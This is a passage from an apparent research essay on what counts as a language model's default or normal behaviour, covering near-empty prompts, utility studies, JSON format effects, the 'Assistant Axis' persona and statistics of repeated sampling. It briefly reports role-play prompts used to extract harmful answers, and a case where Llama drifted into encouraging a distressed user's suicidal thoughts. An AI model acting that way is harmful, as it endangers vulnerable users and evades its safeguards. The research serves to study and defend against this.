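A more practical candidate is the finished model without a system prompt. This removes the operator's instructions but keeps the user's message and the chat template, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Post-training has taught the model how to respond to text in that format, so an evaluator who wants to remove this influence also has to remove the template.

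### Near-empty prompts

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) sampled 16,000 texts from each of 16 post-trained models from four families. They wrote 36 short prompts with no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down", along with some that contained only punctuation. They used no chat template and had another language model label the topics of the texts.

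The families wrote about different things. Programming made up 27.1% of the texts from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, and mathematics another 24.6%. Literature was the largest category for Meta's Llama models, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models produced religious text 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. A simple classifier could identify the right family from a single text 80% of the time and the right model 50% of the time. The results barely changed when Kwon and Zou randomly split the prompts of each style into two halves. This is good evidence that behaviour under a given set of near-empty prompts is stable.

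The absence of a topic in an opening is only limited evidence that nothing interferes with the model's choice of topic, because the opening can still resemble those of some kinds of text more than others. Topics changed with the style of the prompt. Openings like "This article presents," led to more text about medicine and biology, while openings like "Actually," led to more about mathematics and programming.

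Removing the template also has a large effect. A model that receives "Let's think step by step" often asks what the user would like to think through when there is a template, but starts writing about something when there isn't. Kwon and Zou also repeated an experiment from *Artificial Hivemind* in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Most of the metaphors written with the template described time as a river or a weaver, while those written without it were much more varied and included mirrors, architects and currencies.

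A post-trained model is in an unfamiliar situation without its template, and its output sometimes degrades. About 6.8% of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase, and the rate for Qwen was 10.3%. The result therefore may not show that the template suppresses the model's true variety. If scientists removed an animal from every habitat it had lived in, its behaviour might be revealing, but they wouldn't normally treat it as the animal's baseline.

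It is also unclear how much these tendencies explain. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, yet Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other models on tests of legal knowledge. They attribute this to the difference between a prompt that sets a task and one that sets almost none. Topic frequencies might still predict more closely related behaviour, such as which examples a model chooses when a user leaves the subject open, but that would need its own test.

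### The case for stable preferences

Other researchers have looked for stability in models' forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

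They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for all of a model's choices. Their method gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The predicted probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ depends on the difference $d$ between the average utilities and on the combined spread $s$:

$$\text{probability} = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

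Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer the outcome with the higher average utility about 84% of the time. The more accurately the fitted utilities predict the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, compared with the quarter expected from coin flips. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

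They also tested whether the utilities predict behaviour outside the forced choices, as the third premise requires. In one open-ended question, the model had to name the painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of such questions. This supports the view that a model has preferences of its own, at least for the kinds of question tested.

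The preferences also held under many changes to the prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes the earlier team tried: translation into seven languages, different phrasing and capitalisation, different labels for the options, and unrelated text before the question. But none of these gives the model a different task, and preferences can be coherent within each situation and still differ between situations. A traveller might consistently rank hotels by price when she is paying and by comfort when her employer is, and neither ranking would be circular.

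### The neutral prompt as one more context

Trhlik and colleagues therefore asked models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth version, the neutral prompt, contained only the question. In the other four, a line at the start named the task and a line at the end told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing. The team collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

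The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, some fairly objective, such as life expectancy, and others subjective, such as which country has better vibes. Across the five models, 37% of the comparisons between two contexts showed a statistically significant difference. In further tests on Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing the question in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). At a 5% significance threshold, about one comparison in twenty would appear significant by chance, so temperature had no clear effect.

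The second experiment measured utilities for 50 outcomes, using much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes ranked in a similar order in every context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. This is partly because the list included both nuclear war and losing a dollar, which almost any set of values would rank the same way. On average across the models, 61% of the outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

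The relative values shifted more. Suppose a model gives one outcome twice the utility of another when writing a school essay, and five times the utility when writing a Reddit post. The exchange rate between them has changed by a factor of 2.5. Trhlik and colleagues calculated this factor for every pair of outcomes, dividing the largest exchange rate in the five contexts by the smallest. The median factor averaged 2.47 across the five models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

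Part of the 2.47 figure would appear even if context made no difference, because the largest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the smallest. The typical change between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Exchange rates also become very unstable when the second outcome has a utility near zero, which probably helps explain the most extreme shifts. But some of the changes in ranking, which don't depend on these ratios, were also striking. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

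Someone who believes in stable preferences can reply that not all of these choices reflect the model's own preferences. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would choose, just as a speechwriter may argue for a policy she opposes. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects. On the stable-preference view, only the neutral prompt shows what the model prefers.

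But a bare question also creates expectations, and the results under the neutral prompt were closer to an extreme than to the middle. The models reasoned in a formal style, somewhat like a school essay, and hedged more than in any other context. Only the Reddit utilities differed more from those in the other contexts. In the experiment on countries, all five models ranked richer Western countries and others in the "Global North" higher under the neutral prompt than on average.

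An audit using only the neutral prompt would therefore give a misleading idea of how the model ranks countries in most of these tasks. The neutral prompt isn't necessarily interfering, though, since the other four tasks might all push a model in the same direction. Averaging the five contexts wouldn't uncover a natural ranking, because another researcher could have picked five different tasks.

### One answer in chat and another in JSON

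A change of context can be much smaller than a new writing task. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) used an earlier version of the one-word test, with 44 models and 31 prompts, and asked for the reply in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The question stayed the same, and a person asked for her favourite colour would presumably give the same answer on a form as she would aloud.

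Parikh studied what the paper calls stable defaults, which are answers that a model gives repeatedly but that aren't the most common answer among all the models. For example, Claude Fable 5 names gouda when asked for a cheese. There were 144 of these defaults in the initial test, which had four runs per prompt. Parikh then ran each prompt 20 times in ordinary chat and 20 times in JSON. The defaults persisted in chat, with a median probability of 0.90, but 76 of the 144 (53%) changed significantly in JSON. Many of these changes brought a model closer to the answer most others gave.

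JSON also produced new defaults. When asked to name a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in chat but always did in JSON. When asked for an occupation, it answered "carpenter" 0% of the time in chat and 90% of the time in JSON. Both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra always answered "mango" when asked for a fruit in chat. In JSON, GPT-5.6 Terra always answered "apple", while Claude Fable 5 answered "mango" in 19 of 20 runs. Testing only in chat would not have distinguished the two models on this question.

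The cerulean example is extreme because Parikh looked for answers that a model always gave in JSON and never in chat. Of these, 81% held up over 20 new runs, but they don't show how often a format completely reverses an answer. The 53% figure also applies only to unusual defaults. Format mattered less for ordinary answers. The most common answer across all 44 models stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories.

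Someone who requests JSON isn't requesting the answer "cerulean", so both that answer and the chat answer count as default behaviour of the same model. Counting only chat answers would avoid this, but a programmer whose software always requests JSON would have just as good a reason to count only JSON answers.

Small changes in wording can have similar effects. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, only 30% of the answers were "diamond". When 44 models had to name "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were "diamond". Behaviour under a fixed prompt seems much more stable. Parikh repeated the original 31 prompts with 41 of the models after about three months, and the answers had changed hardly more than expected from random sampling.

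The behaviour that survives a change of context is often behaviour that most models share. Nearly all of them name an oak, and nearly all of them rank saving a life above receiving money. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. This is awkward for an evaluator who wants to describe what is distinctive about one model, since the unusual answers are the ones that JSON often changed. (Not always, as "mango" shows, and 20 runs per format could easily miss a moderate change.)

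### The assistant persona

The strongest evidence for something like a natural state comes from models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the helpful character that post-training teaches a model to play. They recorded activations from three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

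They first had each model answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from a consultant to a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They also recorded the model answering the same questions as itself, either with no system prompt or with an instruction such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

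Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles. A response whose activations lie far along this direction resembles the assistant, and one at the other end resembles a bard or a hermit.

Subtracting one average from another will always give some direction, so Lu and colleagues needed to show that this one matters. They separately calculated the direction in which the roles differed most from each other, without using the default responses. It was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models, and the default responses lay almost at one end of it. Their position was therefore not built into the method, although the result does depend on the list of roles, which a Claude model helped to write.

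Pushing the activations along the axis, away from the assistant, made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. For example, Qwen, in the role of an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing the activations towards the assistant made prompts that use a role to get harmful answers less likely to work.

Lu and colleagues then tried a gentler intervention, which acts only when a model strays too far. If $h$ is an activation and $v$ now stands for the axis scaled to length 1, the new activation is

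$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far along the axis the activation lies, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If the term is below $\tau$, the formula adds the shortfall; otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this method reduced harmful responses to role-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

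This has much of the structure that Aristotle's account needed, with a baseline, a measure of distance from it, and an intervention that makes behaviour more normal by reducing that distance. But the measure explains only part of what models do. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then a harmful request, its position on the axis had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 with the rate of harmful answers, which accounts for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

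The models also moved away from the baseline when no one was trying to make them. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when a user talked about emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. In one conversation with a user in distress, Llama ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties models to the assistant persona.

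A model that has drifted from the assistant persona might return to it when the conversation moves on, for example to an ordinary coding question. The study supports this indirectly, since a model's position depended mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. But the experiments measured drift, so a further experiment would need to switch drifting conversations to an ordinary task to find out how reliably models return.

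The persona also doesn't satisfy the premise that nothing interferes, because post-training is a deliberate intervention. But the persona seems to derive partly from helpful people in the text that the models learned from before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed pretrained models towards the assistant end of the axis, sentences beginning "My job is to" were more likely to describe supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants.

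The persona can still be useful as a default. In a norm of reaction, a trait can stay nearly constant over a wide range of environments and then change sharply outside it. The assistant persona seems to follow this pattern, staying nearly constant across ordinary coding and writing requests but changing sharply in some emotional conversations. "By default, this model answers as a helpful assistant" can therefore be a reasonable summary if the evaluator says which kinds of conversation she tried. But it would be a mistake to infer that the assistant is the real model and the persona in the troubling conversation is not.

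### Defaults that developers choose

In software, "default" instead means the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. Such settings can change the behaviour that an evaluator measures. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn off the reasoning they do before answering, and 22 gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning setting than with reasoning off. Sometimes an outsider can't change a setting. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, the answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. A result "at default settings" describes the model as its provider serves it, and the provider can change those settings without retraining it.

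Developers also use "default" to mean behaviour they intend. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both describe some behaviours as defaults, meaning that the model should show them unless an operator or user legitimately asks for something else. If a specification lists balanced answers on political questions as a default, and the released model takes sides in a third of its answers, the specification still correctly states what the developer wants.

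An evaluator can test how well a model meets such a default by sending it political questions that don't ask for a particular slant and counting the balanced answers. She should ask some in JSON and some as part of a larger writing task, since a developer who promises balance by default presumably means it to apply outside chat too.

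## How repeated samples from a model differ from a human population

Running a model 1,000 times produces data that looks like a survey of 1,000 people. Some answers are more common than others, and an evaluator can calculate an average and a spread. Researchers therefore often analyse models with the statistics that psychologists use for people. To do this properly, they have to decide what corresponds to an individual person.

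### Choosing the participant

*Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) gave people and models a guessing task with invented words. The study had 672 human participants. For the models, it counted each pair of words it presented as a new participant. Its 68 words can form 2,278 pairs, so it lists 2,278 "GPT-4 Czech participants", 2,278 German ones, and the same numbers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes 9,112 participants from two models. With 100 words, it would have had 4,950 participants in each of these four groups without testing another model.

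If we treat the model as the person, these are all repeated answers from the same two participants. But we could also treat each new conversation as a person, or each persona, which is a character that the prompt tells the model to play. We could also treat each prompt as a person, since a model behaves differently across prompts, much as one person differs from another.

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, says the unit of analysis depends on the study. The unit should be the model when a researcher compares several models, the prompt when she compares prompts within one model, and the run when she checks whether repeated runs agree. Lin likens a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a participant who reads 40 sentences in a language experiment. Counting those 40 observations from one participant as 40 participants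 is an error called pseudoreplication.

*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) explains that each participant in a human study is a new draw from a population of brains, whereas a model with fixed weights is a single system. There is no population of systems to draw from, so researchers have to decide on principle whether to count the model as one participant or many.

### A thousand draws from one model

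Answers to the same prompt in fresh conversations may well be independent draws from one model's output distribution, as Lin (2025) accepts in *From Prompts to Constructs*. But they aren't independent in the way different people's answers are, because they all come from the same weights and training. Treating them as separate participants exaggerates the sample size, as it does with repeated runs of one scenario.

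Repeated draws from one model can support a claim about that model, but they are a sample of one for a claim about language models in general. Suppose a model refuses a request in 200 of 1,000 draws. The 95% interval for its refusal rate on that prompt is about 17.5% to 22.5%. That interval doesn't show how often other models would refuse, just as asking one person the same question 1,000 times wouldn't show how other people would answer.

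For general claims, adding models helps more than adding draws, but few studies have enough models. *GYROval* cites a rule that the usual methods for grouped data need about 50 groups. With panels of 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. In a paper on workflow, Lin doubts that any single cutoff suits every study. Lin advises researchers with very few models to describe only those models, and to generalise over questions instead if they sampled the questions from a defined population. The models in a panel may also not be independent of each other, for example when fifteen models come from only three companies.

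Counting repeated prompts as separate samples can greatly exaggerate the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each prompt and its paraphrases as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each row of data separately would have made the sample seem more than 100 times larger. The paper nevertheless reports one statistic by unit in one place and by row in another, an inconsistency disclosed in an appendix.

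Using model answers to plan a human study can also lead researchers to recruit too few people. Lin describes research by Bisbee and colleagues in which a language model's answers varied much less than people's. When they put the model's figures into a standard sample-size formula, the result was a small fraction of the number of participants needed.

### Artificial populations

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, tried to create a population of models that researchers could sample. They took nine models from the BERT, GPT and RoBERTa families, all very small by today's standards, and randomly switched off some of each network's neurons, recommending a rate of about one in ten. They saved each pattern of missing neurons and treated the altered network as one individual, so 50 patterns made a population of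 50. Each individual could go through every condition of an experiment.

Roberts and colleagues first tested whether models give the word "bird" a higher probability after examples that people consider more typical, such as a robin rather than a penguin. The populations did, but the overall correlation was weaker than in the unaltered models. The second experiment tested for structural priming, the tendency to prefer a sentence whose grammar matches that of the previous one. Only the GPT-2 and RoBERTa families showed this preference. For these models, a preceding sentence with the same meaning but different grammar had on average 96% as large an effect, so there was little sign of priming by grammar. The researchers concluded that studies of single models tend to overestimate humanlike effects.

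The typicality experiment supports this conclusion better than the priming experiment does, because the priming experiment added a new control, a comparison with a differently structured sentence, which might have changed the result for a single model too. What such a population can represent is also limited, since fifty altered copies of one network have the same training, and a fault in that training will probably appear in most of them. Roberts and colleagues mainly offer a way to check whether a behaviour persists after small changes to the network, which would be useful for newer models as well. They don't claim that their populations resemble groups of people.

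Many researchers now build simulated populations out of personas. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, describe one system with 8.3 billion personas, roughly one for every person alive. Another system based its personas on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. On survey questions that the interviews had not covered, the personas matched people's answers 83% as well as those people matched their own earlier answers. That is impressive, but it tests only one kind of question, and the same model still generates every persona's answers in such a system.

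### Two ways to reach 2%

Suppose a survey of 1,000 office workers finds that 20 of them, or 2%, shouted at a colleague today. Perhaps 2% of people shout every day and the rest never do. Or perhaps everyone shouts on 2% of days. Over 50 working days, we would expect 1,000 incidents either way. If a few people always shout, the same 20 are responsible for all of them, and the chance that a given person ever shouts is 2%. If everyone sometimes shouts, that chance is

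$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

so about 640 of the 1,000 people will shout at least once.

A single survey can't distinguish between these, but a second survey of the same people can. If there are habitual shouters, all 20 will shout again. If everyone shouts now and then, we would expect 0.4 of the 20 to do so. Psychologists summarise the difference with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between people:

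$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{between}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{between}} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{within}}}$$

The within-person correlation is 1 if a few people always shout and the rest never do, and 0 if everyone is equally likely to shout. If half of the people who shouted on the first day shouted again on the second, it would be about 0.49. The within-scenario correlation used earlier to correct standard errors is the same quantity, with scenarios in place of people.

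For a model, the same split runs over prompts, as in the earlier example of recklessness. If the overall failure rate is 2%, the chance of at least one failure is:

| | Always fails on 2% of prompts | Fails 2% of the time on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, run 50 times | 2% | 64% |
| 50 different prompts, run once each | 64% | 64% |

The prompts here are random draws from the prompt distribution. For a given overall failure rate, someone who asks the model something new each day has the same chance of seeing the failure whether it is confined to certain prompts or spread evenly across them. But a company whose software sends the same prompt every morning is like someone who shares an office with one colleague, because its experience depends on that one prompt. If the failure is confined to certain prompts, most such companies will never see it, while a few will see it daily. Asking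 for a new answer won't help those few, but it would nearly always help if the failure were spread evenly.

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar made the more general point that statistics about a group need not describe the individuals in it. If a few people always shout and the rest never do, the 2% figure describes nobody, since each person's rate is 0% or 100%. Similarly, a relationship between two variables can hold across a group but not within its members. Suppose larger models write longer answers and make fewer mistakes. Across models, longer answers then go with higher accuracy. But within any one model, longer answers may still contain more mistakes because there is more text to get wrong, so a user who asked for longer answers could get more errors.

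Molenaar argued that group and individual statistics agree only if every individual follows the same statistical process and that process doesn't change over time. A model with fixed weights that answers one exact prompt in fresh contexts meets both conditions, so the frequencies of answers in 1,000 draws estimate the probabilities for the next draw. Results pooled over many prompts or models usually don't meet these conditions.

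### Variation within people

People's behaviour varies a great deal, so variability alone does not distinguish models from people. In research that William Fleeson published in 2001, participants reported their behaviour several times a day. A typical participant was sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved, but their average over many occasions was quite stable. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a density distribution of states, meaning the full spread of a person's momentary behaviour, with some levels more frequent than others. An extravert and an introvert have overlapping distributions with different centres. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) describes Whole Trait Theory as adding that goals, beliefs and emotions cause the variation around the centre.

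In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score posts by 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological scales, such as neuroticism and attitude to gambling. Each user contributed three posts, each from a different forum. The average intraclass correlation was 0.26 with one method of extracting features from the text and 0.28 with another, so about a quarter of the variance was between people and the rest was between posts by the same person.

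That second share includes measurement error, possibly a lot of it. When both methods scored posts on the same scale, the average correlation between them was only 0.06. Harry and colleagues reply that the methods agreed much better on the shape of a post's whole profile, with an average correlation of 0.71, but this could happen if both methods gave almost every post the same general profile. If half of the total variance were error, real changes within people would account for only about 23% of the total, less than the differences between people. The researchers also argue that random noise wouldn't give such similar results on all 26 scales, but a scoring method that was equally unreliable on every scale would.

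The study is therefore weak evidence for the exact share. The general conclusion has better support from the decades of personality research Harry and Feng cite, in which most variation in trait-related behaviour is within people. So wide variation in a model's behaviour doesn't distinguish it from a person.

### Varying in different places

Models and people seem to vary in response to different things. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied significantly more than people's when both took personality questionnaires more than once. The models were also highly sensitive to changes in the questions' wording. Lin reports that Oh and Demberg reversed many of the moral preferences of the models they tested by changing only the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Presumably few people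 would change their decision about whom to save because of a label.

On the other hand, models may change too little when the situation changes. Harry and colleagues asked three models value-laden questions while describing the user with one of six psychological profiles. The models, which the researchers call "state-blind", detected that there was a profile but gave nearly the same response to a panicking user as to a confident one. A good teacher, by contrast, would reassure a panicking student before getting to the content. Harry and Feng report a similar problem when models play people. Characters with fixed personas behaved almost the same in every situation, while real people vary far more.

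Han and colleagues found more variation. They gave models a personality in the prompt, such as "highly extroverted", and had them make small talk, negotiate a refund, rank artworks to save from a fire, and comfort someone. The contrast between high and low levels of a trait was strongest in small talk and the ranking task, and weaker in negotiation and comforting. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other two studies. If every character adopts the same businesslike tone when negotiating, behaviour will change with the situation, but in the same way for everyone.

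People differ in how they respond to a situation. Two people who are equally friendly at dinner may differ in a negotiation, where one becomes quiet and the other aggressive. Harry and Feng argue that fixed personas can't reproduce this, and offer a proof that rests on two assumptions. The assumptions matter because a model that reads a persona and a situation together could in principle react to the combination. They regard such a reaction as a prediction about anyone with that profile, not as information about the particular person. Their alternative first selects an identity that the situation might bring out, such as parent or employee, and then has the model play that role. This came closer to real variation on all five personality traits they tested. But the signal specific to each person was close to zero in every system, including theirs, so their test couldn't show that the alternative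 solves the problem.

### Memory, copies and updates

A person's behaviour on one occasion affects what she does on the next. Someone who lost a friend by lying last month may be more honest this month, and her habits reflect decades of such experiences. But when each run of a model starts from a fresh context, nothing in the first 499 runs can affect the 500th. (Earlier exchanges can affect later ones in long conversations and in products that store memories between conversations.) An evaluator can use fresh contexts to repeat exactly the same situation as often as she likes, but the results won't show how the model's behaviour develops over a long conversation.

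Copies of a model also share its faults. The average of many people's guesses is often good because their errors partly cancel out. Lin reports that Aher and colleagues could not reproduce this effect with language models, because the models' errors were not independent in the way people's are. If a model's guesses at the weight of an ox centre on a value 40 kg too high, averaging 1,000 of them will give a precise estimate that is still about 40 kg too high. A doctor with a dangerous misconception about a drug puts her own patients at risk, but a model with the same misconception can give the same bad advice in every hospital that uses it.

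People also choose many of their own situations. A quiet person's diary may contain few parties partly because she turned down invitations, so the situations she encounters are evidence about her. A chatbot receives whatever its operators and users send. The share of role-play in its traffic is therefore evidence about those operators and users, even though it affects how often the chatbot claims to have had a childhood.

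Finally, a developer can change a model's whole distribution of outputs overnight, while a human population usually changes slowly enough that last year's survey is still a reasonable guide. Lin cites research by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in performance between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tests. Providers may not announce such updates.

### Comparing the spread of answers

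In 2024, Mei and colleagues compared GPT-4 with tens of thousands of people playing the same economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. They reported that its behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random person in the group. A large sample of GPT-4's choices could still differ from a large sample of people's. A model that always made the most common human choice would seem human in any single game, but 1,000 of its choices would be identical. Bisbee and colleagues reported a similar problem in surveys, where ChatGPT reproduced average political attitudes but its answers varied much less than those of real respondents.

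*Artificial Hivemind* is a much larger study of sameness, but it has no human answers. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. On their similarity score, random pairs of answers to different requests got between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When different models answered the same request, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba gave the identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

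Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to different requests are a poor baseline. An advertisement for a phone case and an essay on oxygen will hardly resemble each other whoever writes them. They looked instead at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So models do repeat themselves more than this baseline would predict, by a factor of about two to three, but the effect is smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind*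 says that its own figure for unrelated requests is only a reference for the scale.)

The two teams also describe the metaphors about time differently. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters on a two-dimensional map of the answers, one for rivers and one for weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models and found that 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The rest were spread over many less common ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this is arguably more uniform than two clusters would be, but it also means that the models already produce alternatives occasionally.

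The original study also counted how many of the 25 models contributed to the 50 most similar answers. The average was about 8. The number would be 1 if every model had its own distinctive style and about 22 if all were interchangeable. It is hard to say whether 8 is high without knowing what 25 varied human writers would score.

People might also usually choose the river metaphor, since it goes back at least to Heraclitus. Even identical answers don't necessarily indicate a problem, because many people would complete "as busy as a" with the same word. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore consider collecting a matched set of human answers the most valuable next experiment. They ran a small pilot with three of the prompts on a crowdsourcing site, but didn't use the results as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

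## Whether a frequent behaviour is a normal one

Suppose researchers did collect a good set of human answers and found that people compare time to a river as often as models do. They would know that the metaphor is common among both. Whether it is also normal depends on what they mean by the word. A normal behaviour may be one that is common, one that a properly working system produces, or one that people find acceptable. Some invented cases show how easily these come apart:

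| Behaviour | Common? | Working as it should? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal assistant invents a citation in 60% of its answers | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot sends a user who has swallowed poison to the emergency services | No, because few users need it | Yes | Yes |
| A sales bot pressures elderly customers, as its operator intended | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot signs one reply in 10,000 with a made-up name | No | No | Probably |

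Sampling outputs tells an evaluator only whether a behaviour is common. The argument that it also reveals a model's normal behaviour runs as follows:

1. Normal behaviour is what most members of a population do.
2. A model's outputs form such a population.
3. One pattern of behaviour predominates among them.
4. So that pattern is the model's normal behaviour, and a large enough sample will reveal it.

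The second premise is harmless if "population" means the outputs a model would give under a stated prompt distribution, though it is debatable whether those outputs are separate members in the way people are. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### Normal function in medicine

Doctors have to distinguish what is common from what is healthy, and philosophers of medicine have tried to define the difference. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, points out that frequency alone does not determine whether a condition is healthy. Red hair is unusual but healthy, while atherosclerosis, a build-up of deposits in the arteries, is nearly universal, yet medical texts class it as a disease.

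Boorse's account, the biostatistical theory, applies statistics to biological functions. An organ's function is what it contributes to survival and reproduction. It functions normally if it makes this contribution at least about as efficiently as is typical for its reference class, which is usually an age group of one sex of a species. Being unable to walk is therefore abnormal in an adult but not in a baby. Only below-normal functioning counts as disease, so a heart that pumps unusually well isn't diseased.

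On this theory, whether a condition is a malfunction also doesn't depend on whether people want it. A man who hoped to avoid the infantry would welcome short-sightedness, but Boorse still counts it as a disease, and doctors end unwanted pregnancies without regarding them as diseases.

To apply the theory to a language model, an evaluator needs a function and a reference class. The function can't come from survival and reproduction, so she would have to take it from what the developer built the model to do. The reference class is harder to choose. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 8% of harmless medical questions, while the average is 3% for this year's models and 12% for last year's. The model functions abnormally compared with this year's models but normally compared with last year's.

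*A note on being healthy* (Wiśniewski, 2012) discusses the philosopher Elselijn Kingma's objection to Boorse's theory. She argues that the choice of reference classes brings in the value judgements Boorse wanted to keep out. A clinic that compared heavy drinkers' livers only with those of other heavy drinkers would find most of them normal, and biology alone may not explain why this comparison is wrong.

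Boorse's theory also has difficulty with faults that nearly every member of a class shares. If all current models invent citations at about the same rate, each performs at the typical level for its class, so the theory implies that none of them is malfunctioning. Boorse had to add a separate clause to deal with universal diseases. Models from different companies often give similar answers, so they may well share faults too.

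In *Normality as a biological concept* (1994), the philosopher Robert Wachbroit argues that biologists use a concept of normality that is neither statistical nor evaluative, and that the standard definitions of biological function already presuppose it. If he is right, defining normality in terms of function risks circularity. Physiologists also need the concept for explanation, because they describe how a normal heart works and treat actual hearts as approximations to it.

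If an epidemic damaged 80% of human hearts, the average heart would be damaged, but the textbook description of a normal heart would still be correct. A defender of Boorse could reply that the statistics should cover many generations, so one epidemic would hardly affect them. That reply doesn't help with a model that has been in service for four months. Its developers can only compare it with what they meant to build, and sample its outputs to see how often it falls short.

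### Ten measurements of 4,063 airmen

The premise that one pattern predominates can fail even when every single trait has a clear average. In 1950 the US Air Force measured its flying personnel, and Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, searched the records for an average man. He chose ten measurements that were useful for designing clothes. A man counted as approximately average on one of them if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a band that generally held the middle 25% to 30% of the group. Daniels then took the measurements one at a time and removed everyone outside the band:

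| Measurement | Men remaining | Expected if the measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

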